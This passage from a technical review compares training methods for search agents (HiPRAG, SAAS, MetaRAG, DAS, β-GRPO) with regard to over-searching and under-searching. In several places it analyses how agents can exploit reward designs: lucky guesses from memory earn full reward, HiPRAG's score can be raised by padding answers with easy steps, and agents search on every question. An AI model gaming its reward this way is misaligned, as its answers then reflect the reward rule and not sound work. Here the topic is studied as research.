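Zhao and colleagues found that such rewards may be common. The 2018 copy of Wikipedia used in much of this research lacks many of the documents that multi-hop questions need. Of the 9,000 questions in their training set, 3,321 had supporting documents missing. An agent trained with Search-R1's outcome reward still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. On 831 of them, every rollout was right, so the scores were all zero. The other 866, nearly 10% of the training set, had both right and wrong rollouts and so influenced what the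 model learned.

Some of those right answers were not guesses. A passage elsewhere in the collection may have contained the answer, or the agent may have found one fact and remembered the other. Zhao and colleagues say only that the rewards "may largely reflect correct guesses from parametric memory".

They then added the missing documents and retrained the agents, which comes close to testing the effect of these rewards. All agents in the table use Qwen3-8B and were tested with the completed collection. GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO are training methods designed to assign credit more precisely than one score per rollout does.

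| Training method | Searches: trained on incomplete / completed collection | Accuracy: incomplete / completed |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (outcome reward) | 2.23 / 1.72 | 43.7% / 49.5% |
| GiGPO | 1.38 / 1.62 | 44.1% / 47.2% |
| IGPO | 1.67 / 2.99 | 43.7% / 49.1% |
| Tree-GRPO | 1.79 / 2.07 | 42.6% / 44.6% |

If agents learn to stop early because guesses are rewarded, those trained on the incomplete collection should search less. Three of the four did, but the one trained only on outcomes searched more. Agents can also learn from missing documents to try again after a failed search, which would make them search more.

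The differences in search counts may be partly due to chance. When Zhao and colleagues removed the questions with missing documents from training, the choice of collection barely affected accuracy, as expected. But the Search-R1 agent still made 2.11 searches per question after training on the completed collection, compared with 1.72 after training on the incomplete one. The accuracy gain from completing the collection is more convincing because it appeared with all four methods.

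### Limits on turns

Training usually limits how many searches a rollout can contain, so an agent never gets rewarded for searching more times than the limit allows. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B with an outcome reward under four limits. Each agent in the table had the same limit in testing as in training.

| Maximum turns | Searches per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.72 | 49.5% |
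| 8 | 4.00 | 44.3% |
| 16 | 2.51 | 37.9% |
| 32 | 5.40 | 43.3% |

All three agents with higher turn limits searched more than the agent limited to four turns but were less accurate, and the number of searches didn't rise steadily with the limit. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to unstable training on long rollouts. Their text gives an average of about eight searches under the 32-turn limit, which conflicts with the 5.40 in their detailed results.

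The turn limit during training seems to matter more than the limit afterwards. When the agent trained with four turns was allowed 32, it still made only 1.73 searches per question and its accuracy didn't change, so it had learned to stop early. This did little harm on these question sets, since Zhao and colleagues estimate that eight searches are enough for almost any question in them. It would do much more harm on BrowseComp-Plus, where the 7B agents that Qi and colleagues tested made two or three searches and found almost none of the evidence.

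The experiment supports part of the explanation. Training with a low limit can produce an agent that doesn't search further even when allowed to, but raising the limit isn't enough to produce one that searches well.

### Short training questions

Many of these agents were trained on NQ and HotpotQA, where one or two good searches usually find the evidence. If a fourth search rarely changes the reward, the agent gets little practice at recognising when it needs one. This is an inference from the training data. Several studies have trained agents on other kinds of questions or examined how such questions affect searching.

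*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained agents on questions about fictional worlds that required different numbers of hops. The facts of these worlds appear nowhere in the models' earlier training data, so the agents couldn't answer from memory. Qwen2.5 models learned to increase their searches roughly linearly with the number of hops, and did the same in fictional worlds they hadn't seen in training. By contrast, the HotpotQA agent in the DAS comparison made only 0.27 more searches on questions with five or more supporting facts than on those with two.

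The comparison is loose because supporting facts aren't the same as hops, and because the fictional worlds not only removed rewards for remembered answers but also included longer questions. Still, the result shows that reinforcement learning can teach some models to match their searching to the question.

*FORT-Searcher* (2026) takes a related approach by writing questions that are hard to answer through shortcuts, such as a single clue that gives the answer away. It compared 200 successful transcripts on these questions with 200 on existing open-source training questions for long searches. Agents needed more retrieval on the new questions and less often gave the answer before finding evidence for it. The comparison doesn't show whether training on these questions makes an agent less likely to guess elsewhere.

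Training on the open web, where evidence is messier than in a Wikipedia copy, has also led to longer searches. *DeepDiver* (2025) reports that its agent based on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 2.51 rounds of searching and reasoning after reinforcement learning, compared with 1.75 after fine-tuning on examples alone. For Pangu-7B, the average rose from 1.84 to 2.89 rounds and the performance score from 30.3 to 38.1. *DeepDiver* treats the extra searching as a reason for the improvement, but training could also have improved how the agents write queries and read results, as it apparently did for the 14B agent in DAS.

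The choice of model also matters. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's searching increased with question difficulty and then levelled off, while Phi-4-mini-instruct didn't adjust its searching to difficulty. Longer questions and worthless guesses may encourage a model to keep searching, but they don't guarantee that it will learn to.

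## Methods that correct search decisions

An outcome reward does not penalize needless searches, and it gives a lucky guess the same score as a researched answer. The easiest way to correct the resulting habits is to change the prompt. Most other remedies change the training signal, usually by adding a term for search decisions to the reward.

### Prompts

Xie and colleagues tested three prompting methods on OverSearchQA, their set of answerable and unanswerable questions. Correct abstention rose by an average of 11.5 percentage points, but the models gave fewer correct answers. The net effect on accuracy therefore depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If accuracy on answerable questions fell by 5 points, for example, the prompts would raise overall accuracy only where more than 30% of questions were unanswerable. Half the questions in OverSearchQA are unanswerable, but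 the share in ordinary use is probably much lower.

Telling a model to be careful tends to make it more cautious about everything, including questions it can answer. The reminder to ask for clarification in DiscoBench had a similarly uneven effect.

Qi and colleagues tested a prompt that proposes a random action at each step, either searching or answering. The model must reason about whether the proposal is appropriate before making its own choice. Adding the prompt to a GiGPO agent that had trained without it lowered accuracy from 39.8% to 39.3% and raised searches per question from 1.32 to 1.36. An agent trained with the prompt scored 41.7% when tested with it and 41.5% when tested without it. The benefit seems to come from practising the check during training, since adding the prompt only afterwards didn't help.

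### A charge for every search

*SAAS* tested subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each search, since outcome rewards alone may not penalize searching. The agent searched far less, but it became less accurate than one trained on outcome rewards alone, and training collapsed around step 250.

The way GRPO scores rollouts could explain the collapse, if the penalty also applied to wrong answers. Suppose all eight rollouts on a question fail, four after one search and four after two. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, the rewards are −0.05 and −0.10. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the rollouts with one search score +1 and those with two score −1. A penalty of 0.0005 would produce the same scores. GRPO therefore pushes the model strongly to search less on questions it can't yet answer, however small the penalty.

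Penalizing transcript length or the number of retrievals doesn't always lead to a collapse. Wu and colleagues class R1-Searcher++ as a method of this kind, and in their comparison it answered 62.1% of questions correctly, against 60.6% for the original R1-Searcher. The two recipes may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

### Rewarding confident queries

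In *Search Wisely*, Wu and colleagues rewarded confident search queries without rewarding or penalizing the number of searches. Their method, β-GRPO, gives a rollout a reward of 1 if its answer is right and every token in its search queries has a probability above 0.4. A right answer with no search also gets 1, and all other rollouts get 0.

A model trained this way from the start didn't learn to search effectively. The researchers therefore took a Search-R1 agent based on Qwen2.5-3B and continued its training, once with β-GRPO and once with the ordinary outcome reward. The β-GRPO agent answered 34.4% of questions correctly by exact match, compared with 30.9% for the agent trained with the ordinary reward. It also had lower rates of over-searching (19.89% against 21.10%) and under-searching (34.71% against 42.04%), as measured by the memory-with-context test.

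The small effect on over-search is unsurprising, because the rule doesn't consider whether a search was necessary. A correct answer earns the full reward even if the model searched with high confidence for a fact it already knew, but it earns no more than a wrong answer if the model generated even one query with low confidence. Changing the threshold also made little difference, with accuracy of 34.1% at 0.2 and 33.6% at 0.6. In the later *HiPRAG* comparison, where Wu and colleagues gave β-GRPO and Search-R1 the same output format, β-GRPO scored only 0.9 points higher (62.1% against 61.2%).

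### Three rewards for search decisions

HiPRAG, SAAS and MetaRAG each judge an agent's searches with a different detector and turn the result into a reward.

HiPRAG adds a bonus for the share of steps that are neither over-search nor under-search. With the weights that Wu and colleagues used in their main experiments, the reward is

R = 0.8A + 0.2F + 0.4 · A · F · (good steps / all steps).

A is 1 if the answer is right, and F is 1 if the transcript follows the required format. A right answer in the right format therefore earns between 1.0 and 1.4, and a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2.

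*SAAS* subtracts 0.05 for each excess search:

R = F1 − 0.05 · (excess searches).

F1 measures how much the words of the answer overlap with those of the reference, and the deduction applies only when the overlap is perfect. Excess searches are defined as in the detector. Every search is excess on a question that needs no search, and on a question that needs search, any beyond the fewest used in a correct attempt are excess.

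The MetaRAG reward from Qi and colleagues is

R = outcome · (1 + 0.1 · consistency).

The outcome is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Consistency is the share of decisions that agree with the model's belief score.

The perfume question shows how the three methods treat a needless search. Suppose the agent searches for the singer, then her birthplace, and then the location of McComb, Mississippi, before it answers correctly. Suppose also that without searching, the model could have given McComb's location but not the singer or her birthplace, that another attempt succeeded with two searches, and that the belief score turned positive after the second search.

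- HiPRAG marks two of the three steps as good, so the reward is 1 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 1.27. Without the third search it would be 1.40.
- SAAS counts one excess search, so the reward is 0.95 instead of 1.00.
- MetaRAG also counts the final answer as a decision. Three of the four decisions match the belief score, so the reward is 1 + 0.1 × 3/4 = 1.075 instead of 1.10.

The third search lowers the reward most under HiPRAG and least under MetaRAG, but GRPO normalizes rewards within each group of attempts. If all eight attempts at the question are right and four include the extra search, the four shorter attempts score +1 and the four longer ones −1 under all three rewards. With an outcome reward alone, all eight would score zero, and training would not favor the shorter attempts.

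A single wrong answer changes this. The table assumes four right attempts with two searches, three right attempts with three searches, and one wrong attempt in the correct format.

| Method | Reward: two searches / three searches / wrong | GRPO score: two searches / three searches / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HiPRAG | 1.40 / 1.27 / 0.20 | +0.52 / +0.17 / −2.61 |
| SAAS | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0 | +0.44 / +0.29 / −2.64 |
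| MetaRAG | 1.10 / 1.075 / 0 | +0.41 / +0.34 / −2.64 |

The attempts with a redundant search now have positive scores under every method, so training still makes them more likely, though by less than the shorter attempts. With these weights, the added terms discourage needless searching mainly on questions that the model almost always gets right, which is also where searches are most often needless.

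*SAAS* is also limited because it scores its four search-enabled attempts at a question separately from its four search-disabled ones. If all four search-enabled attempts make two searches, they all receive the same deduction, so it has no effect. The agent can therefore learn to skip a search only if some of its search-enabled attempts already skip it.

HiPRAG rewards the share of steps that are good, which an agent can also raise by padding its answer with easy steps. In the perfume example, adding three easy and correct statements from memory would raise the share from 2/3 to 5/6 and the reward from 1.27 to 1.33, without removing the needless search. Wu and colleagues argue that the real danger is a large bonus, which would favour short, conservative plans over steps that might correct a doubtful answer.

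### Why only right answers earn search credit

All three methods apply the search term in the reward only when the answer is correct. Otherwise, an agent could earn reward for searching little, or for acting on a mistaken belief, even when its answer is wrong. If every attempt in a group failed, the rewards would differ only by the search term, and GRPO would magnify that difference just as it magnifies a fixed search penalty.

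Qi and colleagues tested removing this condition, so that wrong answers also earned consistency credit. Average accuracy with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 41.7% to 39.6%, the lowest of any variant in their ablation study, and searches fell from 1.60 to 1.12 per question. The agent averaged 1.00 searches on NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA. On MuSiQue, where questions chain several facts together, it averaged 1.19 searches and its accuracy dropped from 15.9% to 11.4%. The agent had apparently learned to search once and then answer, whatever the question.

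Because of this condition, the agent receives no more reward for five sensible searches than for an immediate guess on a question it always gets wrong. The search term therefore can't train the agent to keep searching on the questions where it most needs to.

The condition also doesn't remove the reward for lucky guesses. Suppose an agent answers a hard question correctly from memory, without good reason to be confident. HiPRAG gives the full reward of 1.4 because the statement is true. SAAS gives 1.0, and if search was available in that attempt, the fewest searches in a correct attempt drops to zero. An attempt that found the answer with two useful searches then earns only 0.90. MetaRAG handles this case better. If the belief score was negative, the guess earns 1.0 and a researched answer earns up to 1.1. But if the score wrongly indicated that the model knew the answer, the guess gets the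 full bonus.

*SAAS* penalizes needless searches only when the answer is perfect, so a partly correct answer can score higher than a perfect one. A perfect answer that took five needless searches scores 0.75, while an answer with an F1 of 0.8 scores 0.8 however many searches it took.

### Which error to penalize

Wu et al. and Qi et al. each trained versions of their agents that were penalized for only one of the two errors, over-searching or under-searching. All the agents in the table use Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The accuracy columns aren't comparable with each other, because HiPRAG counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer, while MetaRAG requires an exact match.

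| Errors penalized | HiPRAG: accuracy | HiPRAG: over-search / under-search | MetaRAG: accuracy | MetaRAG: searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.3% | 6.1% / 47.5% | 41.9% | 2.14 |
| Over-search only | 58.8% | 4.9% / 52.7% | 41.3% | 1.33 |
| Under-search only | 63.3% | 6.6% / 16.9% | 42.4% | 2.56 |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% / 38.1% | 41.7% | 1.60 |

In both studies, penalizing only over-search made the agent slightly less accurate, and penalizing only under-search made it more accurate. HiPRAG gained 4.8 points over its baseline when it penalized both errors and 4.0 points when it penalized only under-search. Penalizing over-search therefore adds little accuracy, and the case for it depends on the searches it saves.

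Wu and colleagues conclude that penalizing both over-search and under-search works best, but this depends on their averages, which give larger question sets more weight. When all seven sets count equally, the agent penalized only for under-search averages 55.9%, against 55.1% for the agent penalized for both. It also scored higher on four of the seven sets. However, much of its lead in the equal-weight average comes from Bamboogle, which has few questions, so the fairest reading is a tie.

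Two other figures in the HiPRAG columns should be read with caution. The over-search rates for "over-search only" and "both" are identical on all seven question sets, which may be a copying error. An agent that searches almost everywhere makes few claims from memory, so the 16.9% may come from a small number of steps. The rise to 38.1% when training also penalizes over-search is still consistent with that penalty pushing the agent back towards its memory.

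Across six combinations of model and training algorithm, HiPRAG's full reward raised accuracy by 4.8 to 11.2 points over the same training without the bonus. The largest gain was over a 7B baseline that scored 53.3%, lower than its 3B counterpart at 59.3%. When training collapsed, Wu and colleagues tested the last stable version of the agent, so this baseline may have stopped learning early. The gains also depend on the size of the bonus. With a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.4, accuracy was 59.6%, almost the same as with no bonus, and with 0.6 it was 62.5%. Repeated runs would show how much of these differences is due to chance.

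### When to start penalizing searches

An agent that hasn't yet learned to use search gains little from it, so penalizing excess searches early may teach it to stop searching. *SAAS* therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the agent gets only the accuracy reward. The second adds the penalty once accuracy on held-out questions stops improving. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, searches then fell from about 2.0 per question to below 1.0, and accuracy dipped slightly before stabilizing.

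When *SAAS* applied the deduction from the start of training, the agent searched 0.95 times per question instead of 1.13, but its accuracy was 40.9% instead of 45.8%. In another test, the researchers sorted the questions once, using the untrained model, and kept those labels throughout training, which gave an accuracy of 42.8%. The labels go out of date because the search boundary moves during training.

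HiPRAG has no separate first stage, but its bonus requires a correct answer in the required format, so the bonus has little effect until the agent can produce one. Wu and colleagues solved the same problem for β-GRPO by starting from an agent that could already search.

### Learning from corrected transcripts

DAS corrects an agent that has already been trained, and it doesn't use a reward. Zhang and colleagues collect the agent's mistakes and pair each one with a better continuation from the same point. If forcing the agent to answer shows that a search was unnecessary, the preferred continuation is an immediate answer and the rejected one contains the search. If the agent answered too early and got it wrong, the preferred continuation contains another search and the rejected one is the agent's original answer.

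The agent then learns from these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred version more likely relative to the rejected one. For each pair, training minimizes

loss = −log σ(0.3 · (Δ preferred − Δ rejected)).

Each Δ is the change in a version's log-probability since training began, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred version becomes twice as likely and the rejected version half as likely, the loss falls to 0.51.

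Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 questions each from NQ and HotpotQA and generated the pairs with agents based on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They report that the training reduced over-searching and under-searching and improved accuracy and efficiency. This design can teach the agent to search again after a wrong answer, which the three rewards can't do when every attempt at a question fails.

But a forced answer can be right by luck, especially on comparison questions, and then training on the pair teaches the agent to guess. The labels are also fixed in advance, which probably matters less than it did in SAAS because DAS starts from an agent that has already finished reinforcement learning. If the 7B and 14B agents shared one set of pairs, however, the 7B agent would also learn to answer without searching when only the 14B agent knows the answer from memory.

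### Does HiPRAG still over-search?

*SAAS* found that a HiPRAG agent searched on 100% of the questions it could have answered from memory, which is hard to reconcile with HiPRAG's reported over-search rate of 2.3%.

HiPRAG's own search counts support the *SAAS* finding. Its 3B agent averaged 1.01 searches per question on NQ, 1.01 on TriviaQA and 1.02 on PopQA, which suggests that it searched once on nearly every question. *SAAS* reports that the untrained model answers 44.9% of TriviaQA questions correctly from memory, so a large share of the searches on that dataset were probably unnecessary. But Wu and colleagues report an over-search rate of 11.0% on TriviaQA.

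*SAAS* used a similar standalone-query test and marked 30.8% of the 7B HiPRAG agent's TriviaQA searches as redundant, while Wu and colleagues report 5.4%. Part of this discrepancy must come from how each team applied its test. A stricter judge of whether two answers match, or a different prompt for answering from memory, could account for much of it.

The two teams may not have tested equivalent agents either. *SAAS* reports 1.59 searches per TriviaQA question for the 3B HiPRAG agent, not 1.01. Wu and colleagues report 71.7% accuracy for their 7B agent on 2WikiMultiHopQA. *SAAS* reports 43.5%, and Qi and colleagues, reusing figures from another paper, report 46.1%. Scoring probably explains some of this gap, since HiPRAG accepts any answer that contains the reference answer, while *SAAS* uses GPT-4 as a judge. However, Wu and colleagues checked 100 of their scores by hand and agreed with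 98.

HiPRAG's reward helps explain why an agent would search for everything and still have a low over-search rate. A search that the detector accepts earns as much as a correct statement from memory, and it is less risky because a statement from memory may be wrong. An agent therefore has no reason to skip a search unless the detector is likely to flag it as unnecessary. HiPRAG still reduced searching overall. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it averaged 1.75 searches per question, compared with 2.45 for Search-R1.

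*SAAS* targets the unconditional first search more directly but doesn't eliminate it. Its agents still searched on 45.9% to 60.6% of the questions they could have answered without search, depending on the model, compared with 100% after outcome-only training. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a much simpler method in which the model generates many attempts and trains on the ones that pass a check. A 7B agent trained this way searched on 52.5% of such questions, compared with 45.9% for *SAAS*, but it was less accurate (45.7% compared with 48.7%). Searching on every question therefore seems to result from reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, not from learning to search in general.

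### What the saved searches would have bought

*SAAS* claims to reduce over-search without compromising accuracy, but outcome-only training was slightly more accurate with all three models tested. At 7B, HiPRAG was also more accurate than *SAAS* (49.8% against 48.7%), though it made more searches per question (2.19 against 0.97). *SAAS* is therefore better judged by weighing the accuracy it loses against the searches it saves.

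The last column of the table divides the difference in accuracy between each pair of agents by the difference in their number of searches. If a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, the result is the highest price per search, as a percentage of the value of a right answer, at which the agent that searches more is the better choice. The figure doubles if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good.

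| Agent with fewer searches | Agent with more searches | Extra accuracy (points) | Extra searches per question | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAAS, Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome reward only | 0.7 | 1.13 | 0.6% |
| SAAS, Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome reward only | 1.5 | 1.97 | 0.8% |
| SAAS, Qwen3-4B | Outcome reward only | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.8% |
| SAAS, Qwen2.5-7B | HiPRAG | 1.1 | 1.22 | 0.9% |
| MetaRAG, Qwen2.5-3B | MetaRAG without consistency reward | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.4% |
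| GiGPO, Qwen2.5-3B | MetaRAG | 1.9 | 0.28 | 6.8% |
| GiGPO, Qwen2.5-7B | MetaRAG | 1.5 | 0.49 | 3.1% |
| GiGPO, Qwen3-14B | MetaRAG | 0.9 | 0.31 | 2.9% |

The searches that *SAAS* removes added very little accuracy. If a search costs one cent, the 7B agent trained only on outcomes is a better choice than the *SAAS* agent only when a right answer is worth more than about $1.30. Each extra search that MetaRAG makes compared with GiGPO added several times as much accuracy, and at 7B these searches are worth their cost once a right answer is worth about 33 cents.

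With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *SAAS* was within 0.6 points of outcome-only training on all three single-hop sets, but it lost 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue, which are all multi-hop. The agent made only 1.30 searches per MuSiQue question, so it may have begun to stop too early, but *SAAS* doesn't measure under-search and can't confirm this. The Qwen3-4B agent, however, gained 3.1 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA while searching less.

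In ablations of MetaRAG, the consistency reward cut searches by a quarter but did not improve accuracy. Without the reward, the agent searched 2.14 times per question instead of 1.60, and its accuracy was 41.9%, compared with 41.7% for the full method. Verifying proposed actions mattered more for accuracy, which fell to 40.4% without verification. Qi and colleagues, however, credit MetaRAG's gains to the alignment of belief and action.

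These differences are small enough for chance to matter. With the consistency reward weighted at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, accuracy was 41.9%, 41.7%, 41.0%, 39.8% and 41.6%. No sensible effect of the weight would produce that sequence, so single runs may vary by a point or more. MetaRAG's lead over GiGPO is more credible because it appeared in all five paired comparisons, which covered different models and training algorithms. The choice of algorithm mattered more than either method. Switching from GRPO to DAPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the GiGPO agent's accuracy from 39.8% to 44.8% and its number of searches from 1.32 to 2.31.

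Qi and colleagues found that MetaRAG training also did little to improve how well the 7B model's uncertainty separated questions it could answer from those it couldn't. The AUROC was 59.5% for the original model and 60.2% after MetaRAG training, while Search-R1, HiPRAG and GiGPO all ended slightly below the original. If the training improved search decisions, it did so mostly by changing how the model acts on its uncertainty. A better measure of belief might help further. When the researchers replaced the yes-or-no score with one that draws on several of the model's layers, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 42.5% and searches per question rose from 1.60 to 1.77.

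Comparisons between papers are much less reliable than comparisons within one paper. *SAAS* reports that a Search-R1 agent based on Qwen2.5-7B makes 1.25 searches per question, while Qi and colleagues reuse figures that give 2.61. Whether a new method appears to search less than this baseline can therefore depend on which figure is used.

### Training agents to keep going

Behavior Priming (2025), by contrast, trains agents to verify what they find and to persist when a search fails. Most over-search detectors would penalize an agent for doing this well, because they count a check as needless when the answer was already right, even if the same habit catches an error on the next question.

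The one-sided ablations give this approach some support even on short questions, since the version of MetaRAG that penalized only under-search was the most accurate in its ablation study. It averaged 2.56 searches per question and scored 0.7 points higher than the full method, so the extra searches are worthwhile only if each counts as less than about 0.7% of a right answer. That is a small gain per search on Wikipedia questions. Extra searches can help far more on long research tasks, as they did when researchers forced GLM-4.5 to continue on BrowseComp.

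The agents in HiPRAG, SAAS and MetaRAG were all trained on NQ and HotpotQA, where few questions need many searches. SAAS also limited its agents to five searches, and MetaRAG to four turns. Qi and colleagues did test their 7B agents on BrowseComp-Plus, where MetaRAG answered 3.49% of questions correctly, compared with 2.65% for GiGPO and 1.69% for HiPRAG. Qwen3-32B, without any of this training, scored 3.61% with fewer than one search per question. Better stopping decisions evidently don't make up for an agent's inability to carry out a long search. For agents that can carry one out, a separate controller like the one Soudani and colleagues tested may be more suitable than a new reward.

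The models in these experiments are also small. β-GRPO was tested on a 3B model, HiPRAG and SAAS on models up to 7B, and DAS and MetaRAG on models up to 14B. A larger model stores more knowledge, so more of its searches could be needless, and a penalty might prevent more of them. It may also be better at judging when to stop searching, which would leave less for training to correct.

An agent that learns to skip searches on a fixed copy of Wikipedia faces a different problem on the live web, because it was trained on reference answers that never change. If it remembers who held an office when the questions were written, training penalizes every search for that fact. On the live web, the same habit would lead it to confidently name that person even after they have left office. Designers could reduce this risk by exempting questions about changeable facts from the penalty, or by including training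 questions whose answers have changed since the model learned them.
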